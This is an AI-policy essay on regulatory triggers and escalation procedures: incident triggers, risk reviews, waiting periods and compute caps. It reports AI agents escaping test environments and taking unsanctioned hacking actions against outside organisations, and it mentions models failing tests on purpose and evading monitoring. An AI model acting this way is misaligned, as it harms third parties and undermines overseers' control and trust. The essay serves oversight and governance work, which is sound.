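An incident trigger is met when an AI system causes serious harm or takes serious action that its users did not authorise. It requires no forecast of what a model might do, because the harm or action has already happened. Incidents also persuade people who are not persuaded by test scores. Two months after OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment, Painter (2026) answered a Senate subcommittee's questions at a hearing entitled "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

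On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during a hacking test with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in nine of 43 runs, and they affected real people and organisations. Behaviour that common is easy to find. If it occurred in only 1 per cent of runs, a test of 43 runs would have a 65 per cent chance of missing it, while a company that ran the model a million times could expect 10,000 cases.

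Finding incidents after the fact is difficult too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records from hacking tests of the company's models. The search found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems, but it missed some records. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August, when Anthropic was assembling material for METR. The company then searched 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and this search found no cases of that severity beyond the four already known.

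An incident trigger rarely warns of the first serious accident of its kind, though a small accident may warn of a larger one. It can also miss harm that nobody traces to AI. And it rewards companies for not looking for incidents, because a developer that searches 481 million records will find more incidents than one that searches none. A fair rule would penalise hiding an incident more heavily than the incident itself, and would define severity in advance so that a company couldn't decide afterwards that a break-in was minor.

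### Outside estimates of risk

A government could also rely on independent assessors' estimates of the risk of a catastrophe, as in AI Futures Project's risk cap. The assessors can consider evidence that no single measurement covers, such as the quality of a company's security or a worrying pattern in its models' behaviour.

The best recent example is METR's October review of another part of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It examined the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough, and much less because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

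They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. For a trigger, this doubt matters more than the reassuring estimate, because a trigger that might miss a higher risk gives little comfort when it doesn't go off. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, the estimate will also need frequent updating as the models improve.

A developer can influence such an estimate through the evidence it provides. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But the internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's November review, which had far more private data,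 shows how much access can improve an estimate. Still, a company that chooses and pays its own assessor would have a reason to prefer a lenient one.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Any trigger can go off for a model that isn't dangerous (a false alarm) or fail to go off for one that is (a missed alarm). Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Combining indicators can reduce both, depending on how many must point to danger before the trigger goes off.

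Suppose that 100 models include five dangerous ones. Each of three indicators goes off for a dangerous model 80 per cent of the time and for a harmless one 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. On average:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught, out of 5 | False alarms among the other 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One indicator used alone | 4.0 | 9.5 |
| Any one of three | 5.0 | 26 |
| At least two of three | 4.5 | 2.7 |
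| All three | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The two-of-three rule produces fewer false alarms and misses fewer dangerous models than a single indicator. Requiring all three indicators nearly eliminates false alarms but misses almost half of the dangerous models.

The strict rule, which requires all three indicators, does even worse if developers game them. A developer that can reliably keep one indicator low will never trigger it. Requiring any two of the three would still catch 64 per cent of that developer's dangerous models, and requiring only one would catch 96 per cent.

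In practice, the indicators' errors will be related. Training compute and perplexity can both fail to reflect a gain from reinforcement learning, and a model that fails tests on purpose would lower both its ability test results and its general score. If three indicators were always wrong in the same cases, using all three would be no better than using one. A regulator should therefore choose indicators with different weaknesses, for example a capability score from outside testers, the company's records of how much research its agents do, and a count of serious incidents.

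The warning signs were mixed in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's perplexity was falling seven times faster than before, agents from two companies had got into outside systems, and METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its warning threshold for automated research. But METR also judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low. If any one sign were enough to trigger an outside review, one would have started, which seems right because a review is a small burden. It would have been much harder to defend halting development on a single sign, since the fall in perplexity alone may only reflect a company catching up.

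## What should happen when a trigger is reached?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The government had published no trigger beforehand. That month's executive order on reviewing powerful models before release described its framework as voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

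A government doesn't need a written procedure to restrict a model. But without a published trigger, other developers couldn't tell how capable their models could become before they were restricted too, or which safeguards would prevent that. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework.

### What a procedure has to settle

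Somebody has to declare that a reading has reached the trigger. A developer can do this for planned training compute, because the figure comes from its own plans and auditors can check it later, but it shouldn't judge vaguer readings. METR couldn't say for certain whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own threshold for automated research, and a company facing that uncertainty will tend to decide that its models haven't. Officials have less to gain from a low reading, but they may want to punish one company or protect another. If an outside assessor reports the reading and an official decides what follows, neither controls the whole outcome.

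The next step can follow automatically or depend on a decision. A single indicator with the error rates assumed earlier flags 9.5 harmless models for every four dangerous ones, so an automatic halt would usually be a mistake. Suppose the flag automatically leads to an outside test that 90 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of harmless ones fail. If the test's errors are unrelated to the indicator's, 3.6 dangerous models and 0.5 harmless ones fail both. The test removes nearly all the false alarms and misses only 0.4 of the four dangerous models flagged.

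Steps that impose little burden can therefore be automatic, while more burdensome ones should wait for better evidence. But officials may back down when it is time to take a burdensome step, as Kydland and Prescott's argument implies. A short automatic hold that lasts until someone decides would help, because an official who wanted to let the model through would have to say so and give reasons.

Each step also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if officials miss it. If a missed deadline counts as permission, a company with a dangerous model only has to wait for an overworked office to run out of time. Counting it as refusal lets officials block a company by doing nothing, which could be expensive for the company. At $2 per chip-hour, 200,000 idle chips cost almost $10 million a day, though a company could usually find other work for them. It seems sensible to treat a missed deadline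 as permission after a light step and as refusal after a severe one, with a fixed date on which even a severe restriction lapses unless officials renew it.

Companies will want to appeal restrictions. If an appeal suspends the restriction, a company can finish a three-month training run before any court rules. If the restriction stays in force during the appeal, the company may lose its lead because of a mistake. A specialist court that has to rule within a few weeks would limit the damage in both cases.

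The condition for lifting a restriction matters as much as the trigger. A restriction that ends on a set date is hard to abuse, but it ends even if nothing has become safer. A restriction that ends when the model passes a stated test gives the developer a reason to fix the problem. If officials can lift a restriction whenever they are satisfied, they can respond to surprises, but they can also use that power to bargain with the developer.

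The law itself may need an expiry date, because its indicators will become outdated. The expiry date shouldn't coincide with the end of any restriction, or a restricted company will have a strong reason to lobby against renewing the law.

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, already contains several steps of an escalation procedure. Amodei's November essay proposes principles for American legislation that would cover almost all of them. The five principles, as reported by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, are:

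- a risk assessment every time a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents;
- mandatory testing by government agencies or testers they license, with a government power to block both releases and internal training;
- embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee;
- a waiting period before a much more capable model may help to improve its successors;
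- capability thresholds that block the training or use of models without matching gains in safety and security.

### Notice before training

The mildest step is to tell the government about a large training run before it begins. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training, as appropriate. They also promised to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, details that they couldn't publish.

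In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) lists what such a notice could contain. A company would give the expected training dates and compute, describe the training data, and predict how capable the model would be and whether it would approach a danger threshold. It would explain how it planned to watch for surprises during training. It would say where the data centres were, who owned them, how it protected them, and which teams would test the model and for how long.

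These items are useful partly because officials can check them against one another. Suppose a company declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that will keep 100,000 chips busy for 60 days. If each chip sustains 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the run will use about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about three times the declared figure. The company may have a good explanation, such as reserving the chips for longer than it needs them, but officials would know to ask before the run started.

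Notice can also shorten the later steps, because testers who know when a model will be ready can keep staff free for it. It also lets security agencies help protect the data centre from spies and saboteurs.

Companies may object that disclosing dates and compute would show competitors their release plans and costs. Belfield would weigh that harm against the public benefit of disclosing each item, and would give some details only to governments. The paperwork should take little effort, since a company planning such an expensive run already has the information. Predicted capability is the least dependable item, because developers can't reliably foresee which individual skills a larger model will gain.

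European law already requires a simpler notice. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. It doesn't need the Commission's approval to start training. The developer of the 200-billion-parameter model described earlier would know from its plans that the model would cross the threshold, so it couldn't wait for the fifteenth day of training. It could use the notice to contest the presumption of systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

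### Outside testing

After notification, the Commission can take increasingly severe steps, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists in order. It can first demand documents and any other information it needs to check the developer's compliance. The European Commission's official text of *Article 91* requires each demand to set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

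If a developer's answers aren't enough, or if the Commission's AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, the office may evaluate the model. An alert from the EU AI Act's scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Commission to appoint independent experts for the evaluation and to request access to the model, including its source code. The developer must comply by the deadline in the request or face a fine.

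Crossing the compute threshold automatically creates duties for the developer, but everything the Commission does afterwards is discretionary. Articles 91 and 92 give the Commission no deadline for acting on what it learns. It can therefore concentrate on the most worrying models, but a worrying model may also wait a long time before anyone examines it.

The Commission began using these powers within weeks of gaining them. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells that report, adds that the AI Office had sent both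 companies requests after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet begun a formal evaluation or issued an order.

Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because the models escaped while the companies were testing them. The answer matters for automated AI research because the most dangerous use of a model may take place entirely inside the company that built it. Amodei's principles avoid the problem by requiring risk assessments for internal use as well as for release.

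Staffing is another limit. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. If a thorough evaluation took 12 people eight weeks, the unit could complete about 19 a year if it did nothing else. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had already identified 33 models that were probably above the European threshold. Independent experts could take on some of the work, but a commitment to test every model above that threshold would require a much larger staff or a higher threshold.

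Embedded evaluators would avoid part of this problem because they would already know the company when a trigger was reached. According to Parekh, Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would write them into state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, describes the bill as a tougher version of SB 53 that would also lower the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25.

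### Required safeguards

When a test finds a danger, the usual next step is to make the developer reduce it. In the EU, *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request measures that reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. A developer can avoid a request by offering its own measures, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case.

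Such settlements are quick and use the developer's knowledge of its own model. But they let the developer propose its own obligations after the danger has appeared, when it has the most to lose from strict ones. If the Commission had published in advance which safeguards each test result would require, it would be in a stronger position to refuse a weak offer.

According to Stan, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $1.5 billion. That is a serious penalty, but it may not deter a company that expects the model to bring in much more.

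Amodei would give the US government a stronger power, to block a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. Decisions would have to follow a well-defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". The June withdrawal is a good argument for requiring such a process.

Deciding what counts as unacceptable is harder. In October, TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported on a leaked draft of Anthropic's proposals for a federal law. The draft would have let the government block models only if they threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses the same figures to define a catastrophic risk.

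A limit on damage is hard to apply without a limit on probability. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths will most likely cause none, yet it is far more dangerous than one certain to cause 51 minor injuries. Tests also measure what a model can do, such as break into a network or guide an amateur through a laboratory procedure, rather than how many people it would kill, so someone has to estimate the harm from the results. A law could let the official rely on the test result, as with Karnofsky's tripwires, and leave the estimate of deaths to the people who choose the test.

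Amodei has since distanced himself from parts of the draft. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese report on his 7 December post, he conceded that Anthropic shouldn't have presented the draft as a complete bill and that it would have overridden too much state law. He promised that the company would support the five principles. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as also wanting companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have complied with the law. Otherwise a developer that had installed the required safeguards would have less reason to fix a danger the regulator had missed.

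### A waiting period

A waiting period doesn't require anyone to judge that a model is dangerous, and the developer may sell the model and study its safety in the meantime.

The proposed waiting periods differ in length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. In August, AI Futures Project suggested about nine months. California's SB 27, another bill introduced on 7 December, includes a waiting period but leaves its length blank.

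How much time the rule gains depends on how much the new model would have speeded up research. While a company waits, it can carry on with its previous model. As long as the waiting period ends before the company finishes its next model,

delay to the next model = waiting period × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one)

Suppose that the next model takes a year of work at unaided human speed, and that the old model doubles that speed. The table compares a new model that would raise the speed to three times the unaided rate with one that would raise it to ten times:

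| Waiting period | Delay if research would go 3 times as fast | Delay if it would go 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 20 days | 48 days |
| 90 days | 30 days | 72 days |
| Nine months | 61 days | 146 days |

In the last row, the company finishes its next model with the old model's help before the waiting period ends, so a longer wait would add no further delay. The speeds are invented, and a chip shortage would shorten all the delays. But the delay grows with the acceleration that the new model would cause, which supports AI Futures Project's case for the rule.

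How easily a company can get round the rule depends on the wording. Amodei's version covers frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide what is significant. SB 27 covers every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which removes the need for that judgement. Its waiting period starts when the developer last changed the model's weights, so a company couldn't wait out the period with an early version and then improve it.

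In both versions the restriction ends after a set period, even if testers have found something alarming. A better rule would make that period a minimum and extend it while a serious finding remained unresolved.

### A cap on research compute

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would also limit the share of compute that the largest developers may use to improve their models. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They advised one of the bill's sponsors and strongly support it, but they list many of its weaknesses.

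The cap and the waiting period would apply from 1 April 2027 to "very large frontier developers". These are companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research over the past year, including staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The capped research includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill doesn't yet give the percentage for the cap.

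Both limits are close to unconditional pacing, since a company can't escape them by making its models safer. From July 2027, the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which normally coordinates disaster response, could limit the rate of AI progress in other ways or require companies to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. Mowshowitz says these powers could extend to absolute limits on capability. They would be discretionary, and the office would have to hire many AI specialists to use them well.

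Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Adjustments would be necessary because a fixed percentage allows more research compute as a company acquires more chips. Suppose the cap started at 15 per cent and a company's total compute doubled in a year. To hold research compute steady, the office would have to lower the cap to 12.6 per cent after three months and to 7.5 per cent by the end of the year.

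Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, because a company could do its AI research with a new, smaller model during the waiting period. They think algorithms are probably improving fast enough for such a model to beat larger ones that are several months old. At Ho's best guess of a tenfold gain in efficiency a year, this would take longer, since three months of progress would make up for only a 1.8-fold difference in training compute. But a company might also distil its best model into a small one. If research with small models escaped the cap as well, the bill would achieve very little. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption.

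A frontier developer could also get around the limits by letting a start-up do the research. A smaller company could use the developer's newest model without a waiting period, and its work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results.

Verification would also come late. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes independently verified monthly reports on compute allocation. According to Lifland and colleagues, the bill requires that verification only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator has no auditing power before then. In the meantime, developers would have to stay under the cap but could choose how to measure their own compute, and nobody would check their measurements.

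The penalties may be too weak to make up for this. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or an unspecified percentage of worldwide annual revenue if that is greater. At $1 million a day, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay less than 1 per cent of that revenue for a year-long violation, so the unspecified percentage matters as much as the missing cap.

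Lifland and colleagues think the bill might gain a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. Mowshowitz endorses it too, but wouldn't have a year earlier for fear of clumsy enforcement. Some people at OpenAI also support it, though one known as Roon has mixed feelings about capping a fraction of compute.

The cap is still only part of a bill. White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* reports that the legislature begins its work in earnest on 4 January 2027. That leaves less than three months before the cap is supposed to start. Congress could also override it. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes a discussion draft of a federal law that would block state rules on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced that draft.

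### A halt

A halt can cut off customers' access to a model or stop a company's training. The EU's most severe measures are to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the possibility of such measures on 11 September when asked about OpenAI's agents, but reserved them for "extreme cases". A recall, like the American action in June, keeps a model away from customers. Under AI Futures Project's temporary pause, the company stops training but customers keep their access.

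The right kind of halt depends on the danger. If criminals are using a model to break into hospital computer systems, the government should take it off the market. If a company's agents are designing their own successors and no one understands the results, taking the company's models off the market would leave those agents running internally and might free up more chips for them. An escalation procedure must therefore specify whether a halt covers sales, training, internal use or all of these.

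KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that California's December package of bills would require emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A shutdown plan is useful under almost any trigger, because a company that has never practised stopping its agents may not be able to stop them quickly. According to Mowshowitz, the moratorium is in a separate bill, SB 11, and would be an outright ban rather than a response to a test result.

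An international halt could also be conditional. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would come under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the developers' models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

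Unlike the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, this treaty would let a developer train above the threshold as long as it passed the audits. Governments that don't expect superintelligence soon might be more willing to sign it. But the institutes would need to agree on what is unacceptable, and a country might refuse to let foreign officials halt its leading company over a disputed judgement. A treaty could reduce such disputes by naming the tests in advance and letting the institutes decide only whether a model had failed them.

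### A worked procedure

The table at the end of this section combines these steps. All its levels and deadlines are invented for illustration. It assumes a national regulator with its own testers and embedded evaluators in every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and training.

Only the first two rows would apply to most models. A developer would give notice while it was still preparing the run, so this would not delay the run. Testing could delay the release by up to 45 days, or less if the testers began on early versions during training. If the testers found nothing or missed their deadline, the developer could release the model.

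The hacking trigger is deliberately sensitive. After a single success the developer would have to add safeguards, but it could carry on with its other work.

A halt would require two separate signs of danger in the same model. The regulator could impose it the same day, but an independent panel would have to confirm it within 14 days. If the panel missed that deadline, the halt would stay in force, but for no more than 90 days without a new decision with published reasons.

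A company could appeal any decision to a specialist court, which would have 30 days to rule while the restriction stayed in force. The regulator could change a level only for runs that hadn't started. The law would expire after five years unless the legislature renewed it, but restrictions already in force would continue until the conditions for lifting them were met.

| Indicator | Level | Decider | Deadline | Action | Condition for release |
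|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned training compute | A tenth of the largest known run | The developer, from its own plans | 30 days before training | Notice to the regulator | None; training may start on the planned date |
| End of a notified run, or a serious incident | Any | Automatic | 45 days | Outside testing, with no new release meanwhile | Testers find no dangerous ability, or the deadline passes |
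| Outside test of hacking ability | One success in 100 attempts | Regulator, on the testers' report | 14 days | Safeguards required before release | A second team fails to get past the safeguards |
| Week-long research tasks that AI completes alone | 50% | Outside auditor | Applies to the next model | 90-day waiting period | 90 days pass and no serious finding is open |
| The same | 80% | Regulator, on the auditor's figures | 30 days | Research compute capped at 15% of the total | Evaluators confirm that people can still check the research; quarterly review |
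| Serious incident, evasion of monitoring, failed safeguards | Any two in the same model | Regulator, then an independent panel | Same day; panel rules within 14 days | Halt to the model's sale, further training and internal use | A repaired version passes outside tests, or 90 days pass without renewal |

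## Would a trigger act early enough to matter?

Testing under that procedure may take 45 days and the regulator's decision another 14, and the company can use its new model for research in the meantime. If AI is improving quickly, the company may have a much more capable model by the time the regulator imposes a restriction. The restriction is then worth imposing only if it gains enough time.

### From a reading to a restriction

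Under a simpler procedure, a company would report every two weeks, the interval Larsen and Dean suggest for compute disclosures, so the regulator might learn of a change up to two weeks after it happened. If testers then needed four weeks and officials needed another four to decide, the restriction would arrive up to ten weeks after the change.

By Epoch AI's estimate, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In ten weeks, that makes

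14 × 10/52 = 2.7 points.

At five times the speed, the gain would be 13.5 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Ten weeks may be optimistic. On 5 November, METR concluded that the models Anthropic had 16 weeks earlier, on 15 July, had plausibly crossed the company's warning threshold for automated research. Nobody had yet decided what to do about it. The middle row below uses the recent trend for Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the index, about 29 points a year (dprkay 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*).

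| Speed of progress | Gain in 10 weeks | Gain in 16 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 29 points a year | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| 70 points a year | 13.5 | 21.5 |

A trigger has to be at least this far below the level that people consider dangerous, with extra room for measurement error, which can reach 4 points on this index, and for jumps in score from one model to the next. A single model raised the record from 169 to 174, so a trigger set just above 169 would have gone off only when the record was already almost 5 points past it.

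Suppose the danger begins at 190, an invented figure. After subtracting 9 points for error and steps, a regulator who expects progress to continue at today's 14 points a year would set the trigger at about 178. One who expects progress to be five times as fast would set it at about 168, which the best models have already passed. But if progress stayed at 14 points a year, the lower trigger would have gone off about 19 months before the danger.

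A short automatic hold would make the choice easier. If a reading above the trigger barred the company from using the new model for research until officials decided, the model could speed up research for only two weeks instead of ten. Two weeks at five times today's speed would add 2.7 points, the same as ten weeks at today's speed.

A waiting period can't depend on a slow procedure, because it runs from the end of training. If officials take ten weeks to impose one, only 20 days of a 90-day period remain, and a 60-day period is already over. The waiting period has to apply automatically to every new model, or officials have to announce it in time for the next one.

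### Is AI research already speeding up?

The newest measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff examined Anthropic's internal test scores, training compute, staffing and use of AI, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The assessment took eleven weeks, nearly three times as long as the example above allows for testing.

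Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do.

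METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure.

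Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of the overall rate of progress implies a much larger increase in effective research labour. Capability grows through better software and more training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier growth and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate. Finding better software takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so tripling output takes 3² = 9 times the labour.

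Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimates a speed-up of roughly ten, because researchers who move faster also run out of easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve, but this is weaker support for Cotra's estimate than it looks. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

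nostalgebraist reads the scores differently, suspecting that Anthropic is getting the benefit of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Although each company's scores began rising twice as fast, nostalgebraist adds, the industry's best score isn't rising four times as fast as it once did, because it has followed whichever company was ahead. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a similar effect in revenue. The growth rate of the frontier companies' combined revenue rose from 3.2-fold in 2024 to an annualised 8-fold in 2026, partly because Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year, made up more of the total.

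dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that one jump, when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the scores quite well. A jump alone doesn't fit once the graph includes Anthropic's unreleased models. Some acceleration since late 2025 therefore seems likely at Anthropic, but how much of it comes from AI is much less certain, and no measurement shows progress at five times the old speed.

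A fivefold speed-up is still sensible to plan for. Davidson and Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimate that once AI could do all AI research, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of better software alone producing more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of it producing more than ten. Recent forecasts of the speed-up have also been too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

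### How much time a restriction gains

AI Futures Project has modelled several restrictions. The milestones in its estimates include AI that fully automates AI research, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work, and the start of what the group calls the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress as AI improves AI.

| Restriction | What it postpones | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
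| Six-week delay to Anthropic's next main training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Fully automated AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | Fully automated AI research | About 2 months |
| | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

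The estimates for the first three restrictions are medians. Lifland stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumption that the rule covers every small improvement to a model. The delay can exceed the waiting period because the rule applies again to each new model. Larsen and Dean call their figure for the cap a rough estimate, and think a year is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover.

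The difference between a few days and a year looks odd until one asks what each measure stops. Anthropic's delay moves one training run and leaves research going. The company can use the chips for experiments in the meantime, and the run will start with six weeks' worth of better methods. What Anthropic mainly loses is six weeks of the new model's help. If that model would have made research 6 per cent faster than the old one, the loss is

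42 days × (1 − 1/1.06) = 2.4 days.

The 6 per cent figure is invented, but it shows how a six-week delay can shrink to a few days. Lifland thinks the modelled figure is slightly too low.

The cap reduces capabilities research for as long as it is in force. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative company, this research would fall from 66 to 15 per cent of compute, a cut of 77 per cent. Over a year, that would remove about 40 weeks of research computing at the earlier rate.

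A simple calculation gives a delay of the same order as theirs. Suppose that the company's total compute triples every year, and that the milestone takes as much research computing as the company would use in the next year without a cap. With the cap, the company gets there after t years, where

15 × (3^t − 1) = 66 × (3 − 1).

This gives t = 2.1, a delay of about 13 months. If research output grows only with the square root of compute, as in Cotra's argument, the delay is about eight months. The calculation leaves out any speed-up from AI, so the result doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but it also can't confirm the group's estimate. The delay would be shorter if auditors failed to notice that the true share was above 15 per cent.

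### Software overhang

Another weakness of restricting only training runs is that better methods pile up unused until training resumes. Lifland calls these methods a software overhang.

Suppose a government forbids large training runs for a year but allows research, and methods improve tenfold in that time, which is Ho's best guess for a normal year. The first run after the ban would then match a run ten times as large that used the previous year's methods, even on the same chips. About a year of progress would arrive in one model, so the capabilities index could rise by 14 points in one step instead of five. A trigger with the margins calculated above might then go off only after the danger had arrived.

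The unused methods can also leak. Lifland warns that China might steal them, or they might spread to other developers who face no ban.

The size of the jump is uncertain. Some methods work only at large scale, and a company that can't train large models can't find out which ones. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that a restriction on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if two conditions hold: the restriction ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Governments can avoid a sudden end by lifting the restriction in stages. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or adjustable taxes. It also warns that a full pause may gain no time during the critical period if it ends before that period begins.

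A cap on research compute also slows the discovery of new methods, so fewer accumulate. But it leaves the company with chips that it could return to research. If Larsen and Dean's company raised research's share of its compute from 15 per cent back to 66 per cent overnight, its research compute would more than quadruple. A cap therefore needs to end gradually as much as a ban does.

### Early and late in a period of fast progress

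A cap and a waiting period gain time at different stages. To compare them, suppose as before that each new model takes a year of work at unaided human speed. Also suppose that early on, the old model makes research 1.6 times as fast and the new one makes it twice as fast, while later the old model makes it four times as fast and the new one ten times. The cap halves the speed of research, which is roughly what the square-root rule implies for a cut from 66 to 15 per cent.

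| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Time to the next model without limits | 183 days | 37 days |
| Added by the cap | 183 days | 37 days |
| Added by a 90-day waiting period | 18 days | 54 days |
| Added by both | 201 days | 91 days |

The cap doubles the time at both stages, but a very short time is still short when doubled. The waiting period has little effect early on but a large effect once each new model greatly speeds up research. AI Futures Project found the same pattern when it modelled limits on compute shares and a nine-month waiting period.

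This is why elifland and romeo would ideally combine the cap with the waiting period. The cap works at once, and the waiting period works best in the later stage, when time is most valuable. A system of triggers would have to start the cap early to gain much time from it, but the waiting period could be law for years and delay almost nothing until AI began to speed up its own development.

### What the models leave out

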